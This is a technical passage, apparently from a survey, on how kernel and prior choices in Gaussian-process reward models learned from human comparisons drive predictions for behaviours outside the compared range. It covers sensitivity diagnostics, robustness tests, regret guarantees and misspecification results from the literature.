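| Kernel | V | U | C | Predicted r(3) − r(1) | Standard deviation | Probability that 3 is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, length scale 1 | 0.787 | 1.729 | −0.269 | −0.34 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
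| Squared-exponential, length scale 3 | 0.787 | 2.902 | 1.021 | +1.30 | 1.26 | 0.85 |
| Linear | 0.787 | 3.148 | 1.574 | +2 | 0 | 1 |

Because V is the same in every row, all three kernels give the data point the same probability density, 0.238, so someone who started with even odds between them would still have even odds after seeing it. But a system choosing between behaviours 1 and 3 should pick 1 under the first kernel and 3 under the other two. The choice switches at a length scale of about 1.33, and sensitivity analysis measures how close a given prior is to such a switch.

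Averaging the Bradley–Terry formula over each posterior gives the expected share of people who prefer behaviour 3: 44% under the first kernel, 73% under the second and 88% under the third.

The standard deviation also depends on the kernel. Under the linear kernel, one datum about behaviours 0 and 1 leaves no uncertainty about behaviour 3 or even behaviour 3,000, so a developer who used the standard deviation to choose the next comparisons would see no reason to ask about either. Under the squared-exponential kernels, the same datum reduces the standard deviation of r(3) − r(1) only from 1.32 to 1.28 in one case and from 1.70 to 1.26 in the other.

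The kernels still disagree if the exact datum is replaced by a single choice, in which one person picks behaviour 1 over behaviour 0, with √2 σ = 1. The Laplace approximation then gives r(1) − r(0) a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.74 under all three kernels. The probability that behaviour 3 is better than behaviour 1 becomes 0.46, 0.64 and 0.72, respectively. The ranking is no longer certain, but behaviour 1 is still more likely to be better under the first kernel, and behaviour 3 under the other two.

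### Removing the free constant

Bıyık and colleagues' kernel removes the free constant by holding the score of an arbitrary reference behaviour p at zero. Its formula is

k(x, x′) = exp(−θ‖x − x′‖²) − exp(−θ‖x − p‖² − θ‖x′ − p‖²)

The first term is the squared-exponential kernel, with θ = 1/(2ℓ²). Subtracting the second term makes the variance of r(p) zero. The result is the same as starting from the squared-exponential kernel and adding one data point, r(p) = 0.

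Bıyık and colleagues argue that setting the reward at a reference point p to zero introduces no assumption, because subtracting r(p) from any reward function leaves its preferences unchanged. The choice of p doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, but it does change their probabilities. In the example with length scale 1, using behaviour 0 as the reference gives a predicted r(3) − r(1) of −0.80 and a probability of 0.21 that behaviour 3 is better. Using behaviour 1 gives +0.11 and 0.55. Both versions give the datum the same probability, so an arbitrary choice between them can reverse which behaviour is preferred. The effect should be small where comparisons are dense, because the data then determine the reward differences whatever the reference point.

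Another method works with score differences from the start. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, use a "dueling" kernel, which they take from earlier work by Pásztor and colleagues. It gives the covariance between two differences, r(a) − r(b) and r(c) − r(d):

k(a, c) + k(b, d) − k(a, d) − k(b, c)

A constant added to every score cancels out, and no behaviour needs to serve as the reference. V, U and C in the example are values of this kernel. It treats behaviours 0 and 1 symmetrically, and its prediction of −0.34 lies midway between −0.80 and +0.11.

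### Far from the comparisons

The three kernels' predictions differ even more for behaviours further from the two that were compared. The table gives the predicted r(x) − r(1), still based only on r(1) − r(0) = 1.

| Behaviour x | Squared-exponential, length scale 1 | Squared-exponential, length scale 3 | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.10 | +0.84 | +1 |
| 3 | −0.34 | +1.30 | +2 |
| 5 | −0.50 | +1.00 | +4 |
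| 10 | −0.50 | −0.43 | +9 |

Both squared-exponential kernels place r(1) at 0.5 and r(0) at −0.5, scores that human comparisons helped to set. A distant behaviour has almost zero covariance with behaviours 0 and 1, so its predicted score returns to the prior mean of 0, which here is also the average of those two scores. The predicted difference from behaviour 1 therefore ends up at −0.50. A longer length scale only delays the return. With length scale 3, the predicted score rises until behaviour 3.5, then declines, and is lower than that of behaviour 1 beyond about 7.4.

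A system that picks the behaviour with the highest predicted score would choose an x of about 1.5 under the first kernel and 3.5 under the second. Under the linear kernel, it would choose the largest x available.

Returning to the mean gives every sufficiently unfamiliar behaviour an average score. This stops a distant behaviour from outscoring the best compared one on predicted score alone, but if some unfamiliar behaviours are disastrous, the model still predicts that they are better than the worst behaviour people compared. The uncertainty around that average is also a prior assumption. Far from the data, the standard deviation of r(x) − r(1) approaches 1.34 with length scale 1 and 3.79 with length scale 3, although both kernels fit the datum equally well.

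Statisticians have studied the same behaviour in problems unrelated to rewards. Cho, Kim and Hazlett (2024), in *Inference at the data's edge*, recommend Gaussian processes for social scientists who must extrapolate, because the stated uncertainty grows as the data run out. They warn that predictions from the squared-exponential kernel, which they call Gaussian, drift back towards the mean near and beyond the edge of the data. In one example, they examine whether handgun background checks in Vermont rose after a 2008 Supreme Court ruling on gun rights, by fitting monthly figures from before the ruling and extrapolating. Many of the later figures are surprisingly high when the kernel combines smooth, yearly and linear components, but the later figures are no longer surprising when a quadratic component replaces the linear one. Cho and colleagues conclude that assumptions like the shape of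 the trend come from outside the data.

Cho and colleagues' simulations are more favourable to the method. They fitted models to two groups that overlapped only partly. The Gaussian process's intervals contained the true effect about as often as they should where the groups overlapped, and more often than that where they did not. But the researchers built the true functions from Gaussian kernels, so the assumed smoothness was of the right kind, which nobody can ensure for human preferences.

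A linear reward's tendency to favour extremes also affected a real robot. In Bıyık and colleagues' mini-golf study, the best shots under a linear reward always lie near the corners of the area the robot can reach, so such a reward can never rank a target in the middle highest. Ten people each answered 15 questions for each method. The Gaussian process then predicted 74% of their answers to further random questions, against 62% for the linear model. Users gave the shots that the Gaussian process judged best 6.9 out of 9, and those that the linear model judged best 3.4. The Gaussian process's accuracy also fell to 62% when its training questions were random, so the choice of questions mattered as much as the kernel did. The test shots came from the same range as the training shots, so the study shows that a flexible kernel fits better inside that range but gives little evidence about what happens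 beyond it.

In the study, the reward model also affected the choice of comparisons. The method picks the question with the greatest expected information, which it calculates from the model's uncertainty. With the linear model, it picked only questions about shots at the boundary. The prior can therefore influence which behaviours enter the queried region.

### Choosing the kernel by marginal likelihood

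In practice, developers rarely pick a length scale by hand. They usually choose the kernel that gives the recorded data the highest marginal likelihood, also known as the evidence:

p(D | kernel) = ∫ p(D | r) p(r | kernel) dr

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the comparisons D, averaged over the reward functions that the kernel makes plausible. Chu and Ghahramani approximate it by exp(−S(r̂)) · |I + KW|^(−½) and maximize this approximation by gradient ascent on the length scale and the noise level.

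A kernel has a high marginal likelihood when it fits the data without spreading its probability over many other data sets. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with data on a straight line. A linear model and a polynomial of degree 100 can both fit the line, but the linear model has a much higher marginal likelihood because it could have produced far fewer other data sets. The paper describes using the marginal likelihood as standard for Gaussian processes and more effective there than cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of training.

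Comparisons can narrow the choice of kernel considerably when they contain the relevant pattern. Suppose people also compare behaviours 1 and 2, and we learn r(2) − r(1) exactly. If the difference is −1, the evidence favours length scale 1 over length scale 3 by about 450 to 1 and rules out the linear kernel. If it is +1, the evidence favours length scale 3 over length scale 1 by about 3 to 1.

Even after two increases of 1 in a row, the kernels still give different predictions one step further out. The predicted r(3) − r(2) is −0.31 with length scale 1, +0.70 with length scale 3 and +1 under the linear kernel.

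With only the original datum, the marginal likelihood doesn't help us choose between the three kernels. If we fit the variance separately for each kernel, the marginal likelihood is highest at V = 1 in each case, and all three tie again. The predicted differences stay the same, but the probability that behaviour 3 is better changes to 0.41 under the first kernel and 0.82 under the second.

Any two priors that differ only outside the queried region have the same marginal likelihood. This is always true of two kernels that agree on the compared behaviours, so more data of the same kind may not help choose between them.

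One way to construct such a pair is to start with any kernel k(x, x′) and replace each input x above 1 with 2 − x before computing it. The two kernels are identical for behaviours up to 1, so comparisons among those behaviours cannot distinguish them. But the new kernel gives behaviour 3 the same score as behaviour −1. In the linear case, this changes the predicted r(3) − r(1) from +2 to −2. The original kernel is a prior for a walker that should go ever faster, and the folded one for a walker whose reward peaks at a target speed.

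A less contrived version arises when each feature has its own length scale, which Chu and Ghahramani describe as a way to select features. Suppose a robot's movements differ in speed and in distance from the nearest person, but every movement in the comparisons took place two metres from anyone. The length scale for distance then has no effect on K, the kernel matrix for the compared movements, so the marginal likelihood doesn't depend on it. The optimiser's starting value for that length scale therefore determines how far a preference learned at two metres carries over to ten centimetres.

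There is still a reasonable case for using the marginal likelihood to set the length scale. A reward that varies smoothly in one place may well vary smoothly nearby, and a length scale fitted to real comparisons is better than a guess. This argument holds only if the reward varies in the same way inside and outside the queried region. The squared-exponential kernel has that assumption built in, since its correlations depend only on the distance between behaviours, not on where they are.

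Lotfi and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even to new cases of the same kind as the data. The marginal likelihood is the product of the predicted probabilities of each data point given the earlier ones. It therefore measures how well the prior predicts the data from the start, whereas a user cares how well the fitted model predicts new data. They propose keeping only the factors for later data points, when the model has already learned something. This conditional version tracks accuracy better in their experiments, but it still includes only factors for data that somebody collected.

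Optimising a more flexible prior can make predictions worse. Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network as the mean of a Gaussian process and trained it by maximising the marginal likelihood. The model overfitted the training points and made poor, overconfident predictions outside their range. *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025) defends flexible learned kernels against the related criticism that they make all the data look too strongly correlated, but it accepts that a higher marginal likelihood does not always mean better generalisation.

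*Maximum likelihood estimation and uncertainty quantification for Gaussian process approximation* (2020) cites some evidence that the fitted length scale can converge to a constant even when the Gaussian process is misspecified, so a stable estimate does not prove that the model is good. In a classification experiment in *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), the marginal likelihood could be used to pick the best of several length scales, 0.05, but that model was still imperfect, and its variance did not show where its predictions were wrong. Cho and colleagues choose the length scale using only the positions of the data points, not the outcomes. They pick the value that makes the entries of the kernel matrix vary most.

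One can also average over kernels, which Chu and Ghahramani describe as the full Bayesian treatment but set aside because of the computation it requires. The probability that behaviour 3 is better than behaviour 1 is 0.75 with equal weights on the three kernels in the example, and 0.50 with weights of 80%, 10% and 10%. The datum doesn't change either set of weights, so averaging replaces the choice of kernel with a choice of weights.

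### What the guarantees assume

Theorists have proved that learners can find the best behaviour from comparisons alone, but their results concern a learner that repeatedly shows a person two options and tries to keep its regret small. Regret is the amount by which the options shown fall short of the best one, added up over all questions. If it grows more slowly than the number of questions, the average shortfall per question goes to zero.

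In an early result for tasks with many steps, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a Bayesian learner with a linear reward model has an average shortfall that shrinks to zero. For single choices, Kayal and colleagues prove that the total shortfall, or regret, is of order √(Γ(T)·T) after T questions, up to logarithmic factors. Γ(T) measures how much T observations can reveal under the kernel, and it grows very slowly for the squared-exponential kernel and faster for Matérn kernels. The bound has the same order as the best bounds for learners that see numerical scores, so learning from comparisons instead weakens the guarantee surprisingly little.

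This guarantee mainly assumes that the reward belongs to the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of a known kernel k, and that its norm is at most a constant B. The space consists of weighted sums of the functions k(·, x) and their limits, and the norm measures how strongly a function departs from the patterns built into the kernel. Kayal and colleagues call the assumption very general because such spaces can approximate almost any continuous function on a bounded region, but the bound on the norm limits which of these functions the reward can be.

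Suppose the kernel is squared-exponential with length scale 1 and the reward function's norm is at most 2. Every allowed function with r(1) − r(0) = 1 then has r(3) − r(1) between −2.46 and +1.77. If the true reward is r(x) = x, that difference is 2, so no allowed function matches it. Kayal and colleagues' algorithm discards options that its confidence intervals mark as unlikely to be the best, so under a wrong kernel it could permanently discard the best option. They test the algorithm on synthetic functions that closely match its assumptions and on Yelp reviews.

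Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, extend the theory to whole trajectories, with one comparison per round. They assume a known kernel whose space contains both the reward and the probabilities of moving between states. For Matérn kernels, the regret after K rounds grows at most as K to the power 1 − (β − 1)²/(2β(β + 1)), where β = 1 + 2ν/d, ν is the kernel's smoothness and d is the number of dimensions. With ν = 2.5 and one dimension, the exponent is 0.70, and halving the bound on average regret per round takes about ten times as many comparisons. In ten dimensions, the exponent is 0.967, and it takes about a billion times as many. Learning may be faster than this upper bound, but a guarantee that holds in the limit can be of little practical use even when the kernel is right.

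Such proofs do not require a kernel. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) allows any class of bounded reward functions that contains the true one. Its algorithm keeps every function that fits the answers well enough, and favours pairs of options that have high estimated scores and whose difference in score still varies among those functions. In the three-kernel example, if the class included functions typical of all three kernels, their different scores for behaviour 3 would count in favour of asking about it.

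The other half of the explanation is that these learners can ask a person to compare any pair of options, so no behaviour has to remain outside the queried region. A developer with a fixed data set cannot do this, and the theory for that case adds an assumption about which behaviour the data covers. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) assumes a reward that is linear in fixed features and comparisons that cover the policies being considered. It justifies the coverage assumption by arguing that RLHF usually keeps a language model close to its starting point. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) points out that even if every answer has some chance of appearing in the data, coverage can be too thin to be useful, because the comparisons may hardly vary in some directions. Its guarantees extend to more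 general data sets with adequate coverage of the features, but not to a reward model of the wrong form, and its confidence bound does not automatically apply to neural reward models that learn their own features.

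## Prior sensitivity and prior robustness

In the three-kernel example, a longer length scale reversed the choice between behaviours 1 and 3. How much this matters depends on how much the prior must change to cause the reversal, and on whether the new prior is as reasonable as the old one. Statisticians studied both questions long before reward models existed. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* describes the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs.

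### Two definitions

Prior sensitivity is how much a conclusion changes when the prior changes by a stated amount. Anyone with the prior, the data and the quantity of interest can calculate it. A decision is robust to the prior if no prior in a stated set of reasonable priors would change it. Assessing robustness therefore also requires judgement about which priors to include and the threshold at which the decision changes. *Measuring the robustness of Gaussian processes to kernel choice* (Stephenson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction, describing sensitivity as objective and measurable, and robustness as qualitative and dependent on the user.

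The earlier example with behaviours a and c shows that decisions based on the same estimate, with the same sensitivity to the prior, can differ in robustness. Comparisons established that r(a) = 2, and the prior correlation ρ between the two scores gave c an estimated score of 2ρ. The sensitivity is therefore a rise of 0.2 in the estimate for each rise of 0.1 in ρ. Suppose that every value of ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 is reasonable, so the estimate lies between 1.0 and 1.8. The decision is robust for a developer who will allow c if its estimated score is above 0, but not for one who requires a score of 1.5, because the estimate could fall on either side of 1.5. The first developer's decision stops being robust if a colleague makes a good case for ρ = −0.1, which would lower the estimate to −0.2.

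### Ranges over a class of priors

The most direct way to check robustness is to define a class of priors and find the lowest and highest answers that any of them gives. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, study classes of the form

π′ = (1 − ε)π + εq

where π is the prior that someone has written down, q is a "contamination", and ε is the amount of error in π that this person thinks possible. With ε = 0.1, a tenth of the prior probability may follow some other distribution q. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, credits Huber with the first analysis, in 1973, of the case where q can be any distribution at all.

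That case has a simple answer for behaviour outside the queried region. Let A be a statement about such behaviour, for example r(c) > r(d), and let P be its posterior probability under π. Let m be the marginal likelihood of the comparisons under π, and L the highest likelihood that any reward function gives them. Bayes' rule for the mixed prior gives

P′(A) = [(1 − ε)mP + ε ∫_A p(D | r) q(r) dr] / [(1 − ε)m + ε ∫ p(D | r) q(r) dr]

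To make this as large as possible, put all of q on a single reward function that makes A true and has likelihood L. Such a function exists because the likelihood depends only on r_Q, the scores inside the region. One can take the values of r_Q that fit the comparisons best and add any values of r_U that make A true. The upper limit is then

[(1 − ε)mP + εL] / [(1 − ε)m + εL]

The lower limit is (1 − ε)mP / [(1 − ε)m + εL], reached when q places all its probability on an equally well-fitting function that makes A false. The distance between the limits is εL / [(1 − ε)m + εL], which does not depend on P. The table uses ε = 0.1 and P = 0.5.

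| m/L | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no comparisons) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

More comparisons move the analysis down this table because fewer reward functions then fit nearly as well as the best one, so m, which averages over all reward functions, falls relative to L. Suppose the comparisons estimate one score difference whose prior standard deviation is 1, and the estimate equals the prior mean. With a standard error of 0.05, m/L is about 0.05. A hundred times as many comparisons reduce the standard error to 0.005 and m/L to about 0.005. If the comparisons determine ten independent differences to within 0.05 each, m/L is about 10⁻¹³, and the range runs from almost 0 to almost 1 even with ε = 0.001.

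For a statement A about behaviour inside the region, the range eventually narrows as comparisons accumulate. If A is true, reward functions that make it false fit the data increasingly badly, so q cannot combine a high likelihood with the wrong answer. For a statement about behaviour outside the region, any answer is compatible with the best fit.

No one would hold the prior at the upper limit in advance, because it assigns a tenth of its probability to the exact reward function that best fits comparisons nobody had yet collected. The limit therefore doesn't show that data make reward models useless. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, note that classical sensitivity analysis computes the worst prior given the specific data observed. They also say that robustness and learning conflict to some degree. Strongly constraining the probability that the priors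 and models may give the data makes the method robust but prevents learning, while relaxing the constraint allows learning but makes posterior values brittle.

The class therefore needs restricting. Berger and Berliner consider contaminations that are symmetric with a single peak, and contaminations that leave the whole prior with a single peak. Sivaganesan and Berger work out the ranges of posterior means, variances and probabilities for single-peaked contaminations. The restriction can make a large difference. In one of Sivaganesan's examples, an observation x is normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. If x = 1, the posterior probability that θ lies between −0.93 and 2.27 is 0.95. With ε = 0.1, this probability can be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.96 if q is arbitrary, but only from 0.945 to 0.951 if the prior must keep its single peak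 at 0. If x = 3, which is fairly improbable under the prior, the probability of the corresponding 95% interval ranges from 0.55 to 0.97 with an arbitrary q and from 0.861 to 0.963 with the restriction.

For a reward model, a more natural restriction is to keep the prior for r_Q fixed and vary only p(r_U | r_Q), which comparisons never test. Every allowed q then gives the comparisons the same marginal likelihood m as π does, so the weight on q stays at ε after the comparisons. The posterior probability of A ranges from (1 − ε)P to (1 − ε)P + ε, which is 0.45 to 0.55 in the example, however many comparisons there are. A developer who has serious doubts about half of the prior for r_U should set ε = 0.5 and accept a range of 0.25 to 0.75. *Local Robustness And Influence* develops a related idea, in which the amount of contamination varies with the parameter but every prior must still satisfy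 stated beliefs. It also gives a way to find the parameter values that influence the range most.

Another kind of class, the density band, limits how far each reward function's prior weight can move. Sivaganesan attributes it to DeRobertis and Hartigan. If every weight may rise or fall relative to any other by at most a factor of k, the posterior odds of A change by at most the same factor, because the likelihoods cancel from the ratio. With k = 2 and P = 0.5, the range is 0.33 to 0.67 for any data. The weakness of this class is that it cannot add weight to a reward function whose original weight is zero. The priors in a band around a linear prior give weight only to linear reward functions, so the band would show no disagreement about behaviour 3 in the three-kernel example.

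Berger and Berliner spend more of their paper on a different use of the class: they pick the prior with the highest marginal likelihood and use it from then on. As with the choice of kernel, this cannot determine a score outside the region of human comparisons.

### Power-scaling

Computing a range requires optimising over priors, which few people who fit models do. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2023) offers an easier check that needs only the posterior samples an analyst already has. It raises the prior density to a power α, which strengthens the prior if α is above 1 and weakens it if α is below 1. For example, a normal prior with standard deviation σ keeps its mean, but its standard deviation becomes σ/√α.

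The method does not refit the model. Each posterior sample θₛ receives a weight

wₛ = p(θₛ)^(α − 1)

and weighted averages of the samples estimate the posterior under the new prior. These estimates become unreliable when a few samples carry most of the weight, so the method smooths the largest weights, warns when smoothing is not enough, and keeps α close to 1.

For the posterior mean of any quantity h, the sensitivity at α = 1 has a simple form:

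d E[h] / d log₂ α = ln 2 × Cov(h, ln p(θ))

The covariance is over the posterior. The mean of h is sensitive to the prior if samples with high h tend to have either high or low prior density. The base-2 logarithm expresses the result per doubling or halving of α.

Kallioinen and colleagues also measure how far a quantity's whole posterior distribution moves, using a distance between cumulative distributions that lies between 0 and 1. They treat a rate of change of 0.05 or more per doubling of α as a sign of sensitivity, but describe this threshold as adjustable. For a standard normal posterior, the threshold corresponds roughly to shifting the mean by 0.3 standard deviations or changing the standard deviation by a factor of about 0.3.

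They then do the same with the likelihood, which approximates having more or fewer observations. If both the prior and the likelihood affect the estimate, the two may conflict. In a model that predicts body fat from thirteen measurements, the coefficient for wrist circumference had a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.09. All the coefficients had the same prior, but wrist circumference varies much less than abdomen circumference, so the prior was unintentionally strong for the wrist coefficient. Scaling the prior to each measurement moved the wrist estimate from −1.45 to −1.86 and reduced its prior sensitivity to zero.

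If an estimate depends on the prior but hardly on the likelihood, the data provide little information about the quantity being estimated. This happened in a logistic regression on measurements of 100 genuine and 100 counterfeit Swiss banknotes. The measurements separate the two groups perfectly, so the likelihood keeps increasing as the coefficients grow, and only the prior keeps them finite. All six coefficients were sensitive to the prior, with sensitivity values from 0.07 to 0.25. Reward models can have the same problem, since fitting a linear reward to comparisons is also a logistic regression. If some set of weights ranks every recorded pair correctly, the prior or the stopping time determines how large the fitted score differences become.

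A score outside the queried region should show the same pattern. With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 1 and the datum r(1) − r(0) = 1 known almost exactly, strengthening the likelihood barely changes the posterior for r(3) − r(1). Doubling α reduces the posterior standard deviation from 1.28 to 0.90, and halving α raises it to 1.81. These changes are large enough that the diagnostic should indicate sensitivity to the prior.

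But the diagnostic does not reveal that a different length scale reverses the preference. Power-scaling a zero-mean Gaussian process divides its whole kernel by α. The predicted difference, C/V, stays at −0.34 because α cancels from the ratio. The probability that behaviour 3 is better falls from 0.39 to 0.35 when α doubles and rises to 0.43 when α halves, and it stays below one half for every α. Changing the length scale to 3 raises this probability to 0.85.

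The example with thoroughness and politeness shows the same limitation. Power-scaling changes prior variances of (4, 1) to (2, 0.5) or (8, 2), but the predicted difference stays at +0.6d. Reaching −0.6d requires changing the ratio of the two variances. In a linear reward model with a squared penalty on its weights, power-scaling amounts to multiplying the penalty by α, so trying several penalty strengths also fails to reveal the dependence on this ratio.

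The result for a linear kernel is even more misleading. With an almost exact data point, the predicted r(3) − r(1) is 2 with a small margin of error. This margin depends on the likelihood and hardly at all on the prior, which is the pattern that Kallioinen and colleagues associate with a well-behaved model. The prediction is insensitive to power-scaling the prior only because every function in the scaled prior is still a straight line.

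Kallioinen and colleagues acknowledge that power-scaling can change a distribution in only one way, and that a result below the threshold means only that the method found no sensitivity of that type. In a model of a bacterial treatment, the diagnostic flagged one parameter but not the treatment effects, although these effects did differ when the researchers refitted the model with an unreasonable prior for that parameter. They also warn analysts not to adjust a prior repeatedly until the diagnostic's warnings disappear.

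Giving the length scale its own prior helps. Kallioinen and colleagues recommend power-scaling only the top level of such a hierarchy, here the prior for the length scale. Suppose this prior gives length scale 1 a probability of 0.7 and length scale 3 a probability of 0.3. The datum does not change these probabilities, so the predicted r(3) − r(1) is +0.15. Power-scaling with α = 2 changes the probabilities to 0.84 and 0.16, which lowers the prediction to −0.09 and reverses the preference. However, if the two length scales start with equal probabilities, the prediction stays the same, because power-scaling has no effect on a uniform prior.

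### Searching for a kernel that changes the decision

Stephenson and colleagues instead start from the decision and look for a kernel that would change it. They then ask whether anyone who accepted the original kernel could object to the new one. They call two kernels qualitatively interchangeable if the user's prior beliefs give no reason to prefer either. A decision is non-robust if a kernel interchangeable with the original changes it.

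Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a kernel k₀, a quantity F calculated from the posterior, and a threshold at which the decision changes.
2. Define a set of kernels near k₀, whose size depends on a number ε.
3. Find the kernel in the set that moves F furthest towards the threshold, and increase ε until F crosses it.
4. Judge whether the kernel that changed the decision is interchangeable with k₀.

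The set in step 2 depends on what the user believes about the function. If the user expects it to behave the same way everywhere, the kernel depends only on the distance between two points and can be described by the weights it gives to slow and fast oscillations. Stephenson and colleagues let each of these weights vary by a proportion of up to ε. If the user thinks the function may behave differently in different places, they keep the formula for k₀ but let a small neural network shift its inputs, so that some stretches of the input count as longer or shorter than they are.

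They suggest two tests for step 4. The user can plot functions drawn from both priors, using the same random numbers for each pair, and check whether the plots reflect the same beliefs. The user can also measure the distance between the two priors and compare it with the distances produced by refitting the parameters of k₀ to resampled data. If the new kernel is no further from k₀ than many of these refitted kernels, someone willing to use k₀ has little reason to reject the new kernel.

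In an artificial example with 24 data points, Stephenson and colleagues counted a rise of just 0.01 in the predicted mean as a change of decision. At x = 6.25, beyond the data, a kernel whose sample functions look identical to those of k₀ produced this rise. At x = 2.0, in the middle of dense data, the same rise required a kernel with much smaller peaks and troughs, which failed both tests.

They then applied the procedure to three real data sets:

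| Case | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate of a hospital patient | Whether the 95th percentile of the forecast 1.5 hours ahead reaches 130 beats per minute | An interchangeable kernel raises the forecast above the threshold |
| Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, with data up to 2003 | Whether the highest forecast for 2019 reaches 415 parts per million | An interchangeable kernel reaches it |
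| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Which digit an image shows | For each of 1,000 test images, a slightly altered kernel changes the answer |

The heart-rate result depends on the patient. This patient's heart rate was rising when the data ended. For another patient, whose rate was below 80 and falling, the prediction could reach 130 only under a kernel with visibly larger swings, so Stephenson and colleagues did not find the decision non-robust.

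The carbon dioxide forecast is a useful test because the outcome is known. Levels reached 415 parts per million in 2019, more than three standard deviations above what the original kernel predicted. A prior almost indistinguishable from the original would have predicted this level. Stephenson and colleagues found a similar lack of robustness when an automated system chose the form of the kernel, so searching more carefully for a kernel that fits the data does not necessarily solve the problem. The researchers also relied on their own judgement. In early attempts, the altered kernels sometimes put the yearly maximum in winter, which contradicts the known seasonal cycle of carbon dioxide, so they left the seasonal part of the kernel unchanged.

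In the digit experiment, Stephenson and colleagues instead imagined an attacker who wants to change one answer without detection, because nobody has prior beliefs about functions of 784 pixel values. The result shows that the search works with many input dimensions, which matters for language. They computed a separate kernel for each image, so the result does not mean that one small change spoils all 1,000 answers.

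The procedure can show that a decision is non-robust but not that it is robust, because a kernel outside the search might still change the decision. Stephenson and colleagues compare this to a hypothesis test, which can reject a hypothesis but not prove it. A finding of non-robustness also depends on how distance is measured. Under two alternative measures, the kernels that changed the decision in the heart-rate case and in the artificial example of extrapolation beyond the data no longer count as interchangeable.

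A more serious problem for reward models is that the distance test compares the two priors only at the inputs in the data. The folded kernel from the previous section agrees with the original at every compared behaviour, so its distance from the original is zero and it passes the test. Only the plots could show that the folded kernel treats behaviour 3 like behaviour −1. For a reward model, a user would have to plot sample functions well beyond the comparisons and have a view on how they should look there.

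To apply the procedure to the three-kernel example, let k₀ be the squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1, F the expected value of r(3) − r(1), and the threshold 0. F starts at −0.34. If only the length scale can change, F crosses zero at a length scale of about 1.33, the switch point. In the more flexible class, where the weight of each oscillation can vary separately, F crosses zero when ε reaches about 0.45. Under the kernel that does this, behaviours one unit apart have a correlation of 0.74, up from 0.61 under k₀.

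Whether length scales of 1 and 1.33 are interchangeable is a judgement about human preferences. Functions drawn from the first kernel cross their average about 3.2 times in every ten units, and functions from the second about 2.4 times. Few developers would claim to know which is more realistic, and the single data point is not enough to decide. If developers therefore treat the two length scales as interchangeable, the choice of behaviour 1 is non-robust by Stephenson and colleagues' definition.

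This calculation is only an illustration. Stephenson and colleagues' cases involve measurements and labels, and no published study appears to have run the procedure on a reward learned from human comparisons. The procedure seems applicable there, because it requires a posterior quantity that changes smoothly with the kernel, and the Laplace approximation to the reward posterior provides one.

### Errors in the model of human choice

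The analyses so far keep the response formula fixed and change the prior. An error in the formula is a different problem because it distorts the scores of behaviours that people did compare, and it is easier to detect. Suppose people prefer a to b 88% of the time, and b to c 88% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts they will prefer a to c 98.2% of the time, while the cumulative normal curve predicts 99.1%. A few thousand direct comparisons of a with c could distinguish the two formulas, but no number of comparisons inside the queried region can distinguish priors that differ only outside it.

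The strongest theoretical results on such errors concern inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's actions rather than from comparisons. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when the assumed link between reward and action is wrong. One common assumption is that people always act optimally. Another is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions more often, and a temperature parameter sets how reliably they do so. Boltzmann rationality reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula when there are only two options.

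Skalse and Abate prove that the optimality assumption is not robust to any error. The Boltzmann assumption is more robust, and still yields a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes. If the learned reward must also rank all other policies correctly, the Boltzmann assumption can be wrong only about the temperature.

The harmless case also occurs with comparisons. If people are twice as consistent as the formula assumes, the fitted score differences are twice as large as they should be, but the ranking stays the same, so best-of-n selection is unaffected. Reinforcement learning is affected, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

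These results treat a reward function as either right or wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the same two researchers measure the size of the error, using a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike and never exceeds 1. They prove that if the algorithm assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong model of how actions change the environment, the error can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, however small the mistake. Two reward functions that far apart have little in common.

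Potential shaping explains the result for the discount factor. Adding 0.90 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step leaves behaviour unchanged for someone whose discount factor is 0.90. If the true factor is 0.89, the additions no longer cancel, and 0.01 × Φ(s′) remains at each step. Entering a state where Φ is 1,000 then adds a reward of 10 that isn't part of the person's actual reward.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can cause large mistakes in the inferred reward. A Boltzmann-rational person who hardly cares about a task behaves almost the same whether the reward is slightly positive or slightly negative, but the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous model of behaviour has this weakness.

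These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, including ones with enormous shaping terms that few people would find plausible. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out that a prior can help. If the true reward lies in some set of likely functions with probability 1 − δ, and the algorithm returns a function from that set whenever one fits the data, then a guarantee that holds on the set holds overall with probability at least 1 − δ. How much damage a wrong response formula can do therefore depends partly on the prior.

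### What a wrong prior costs

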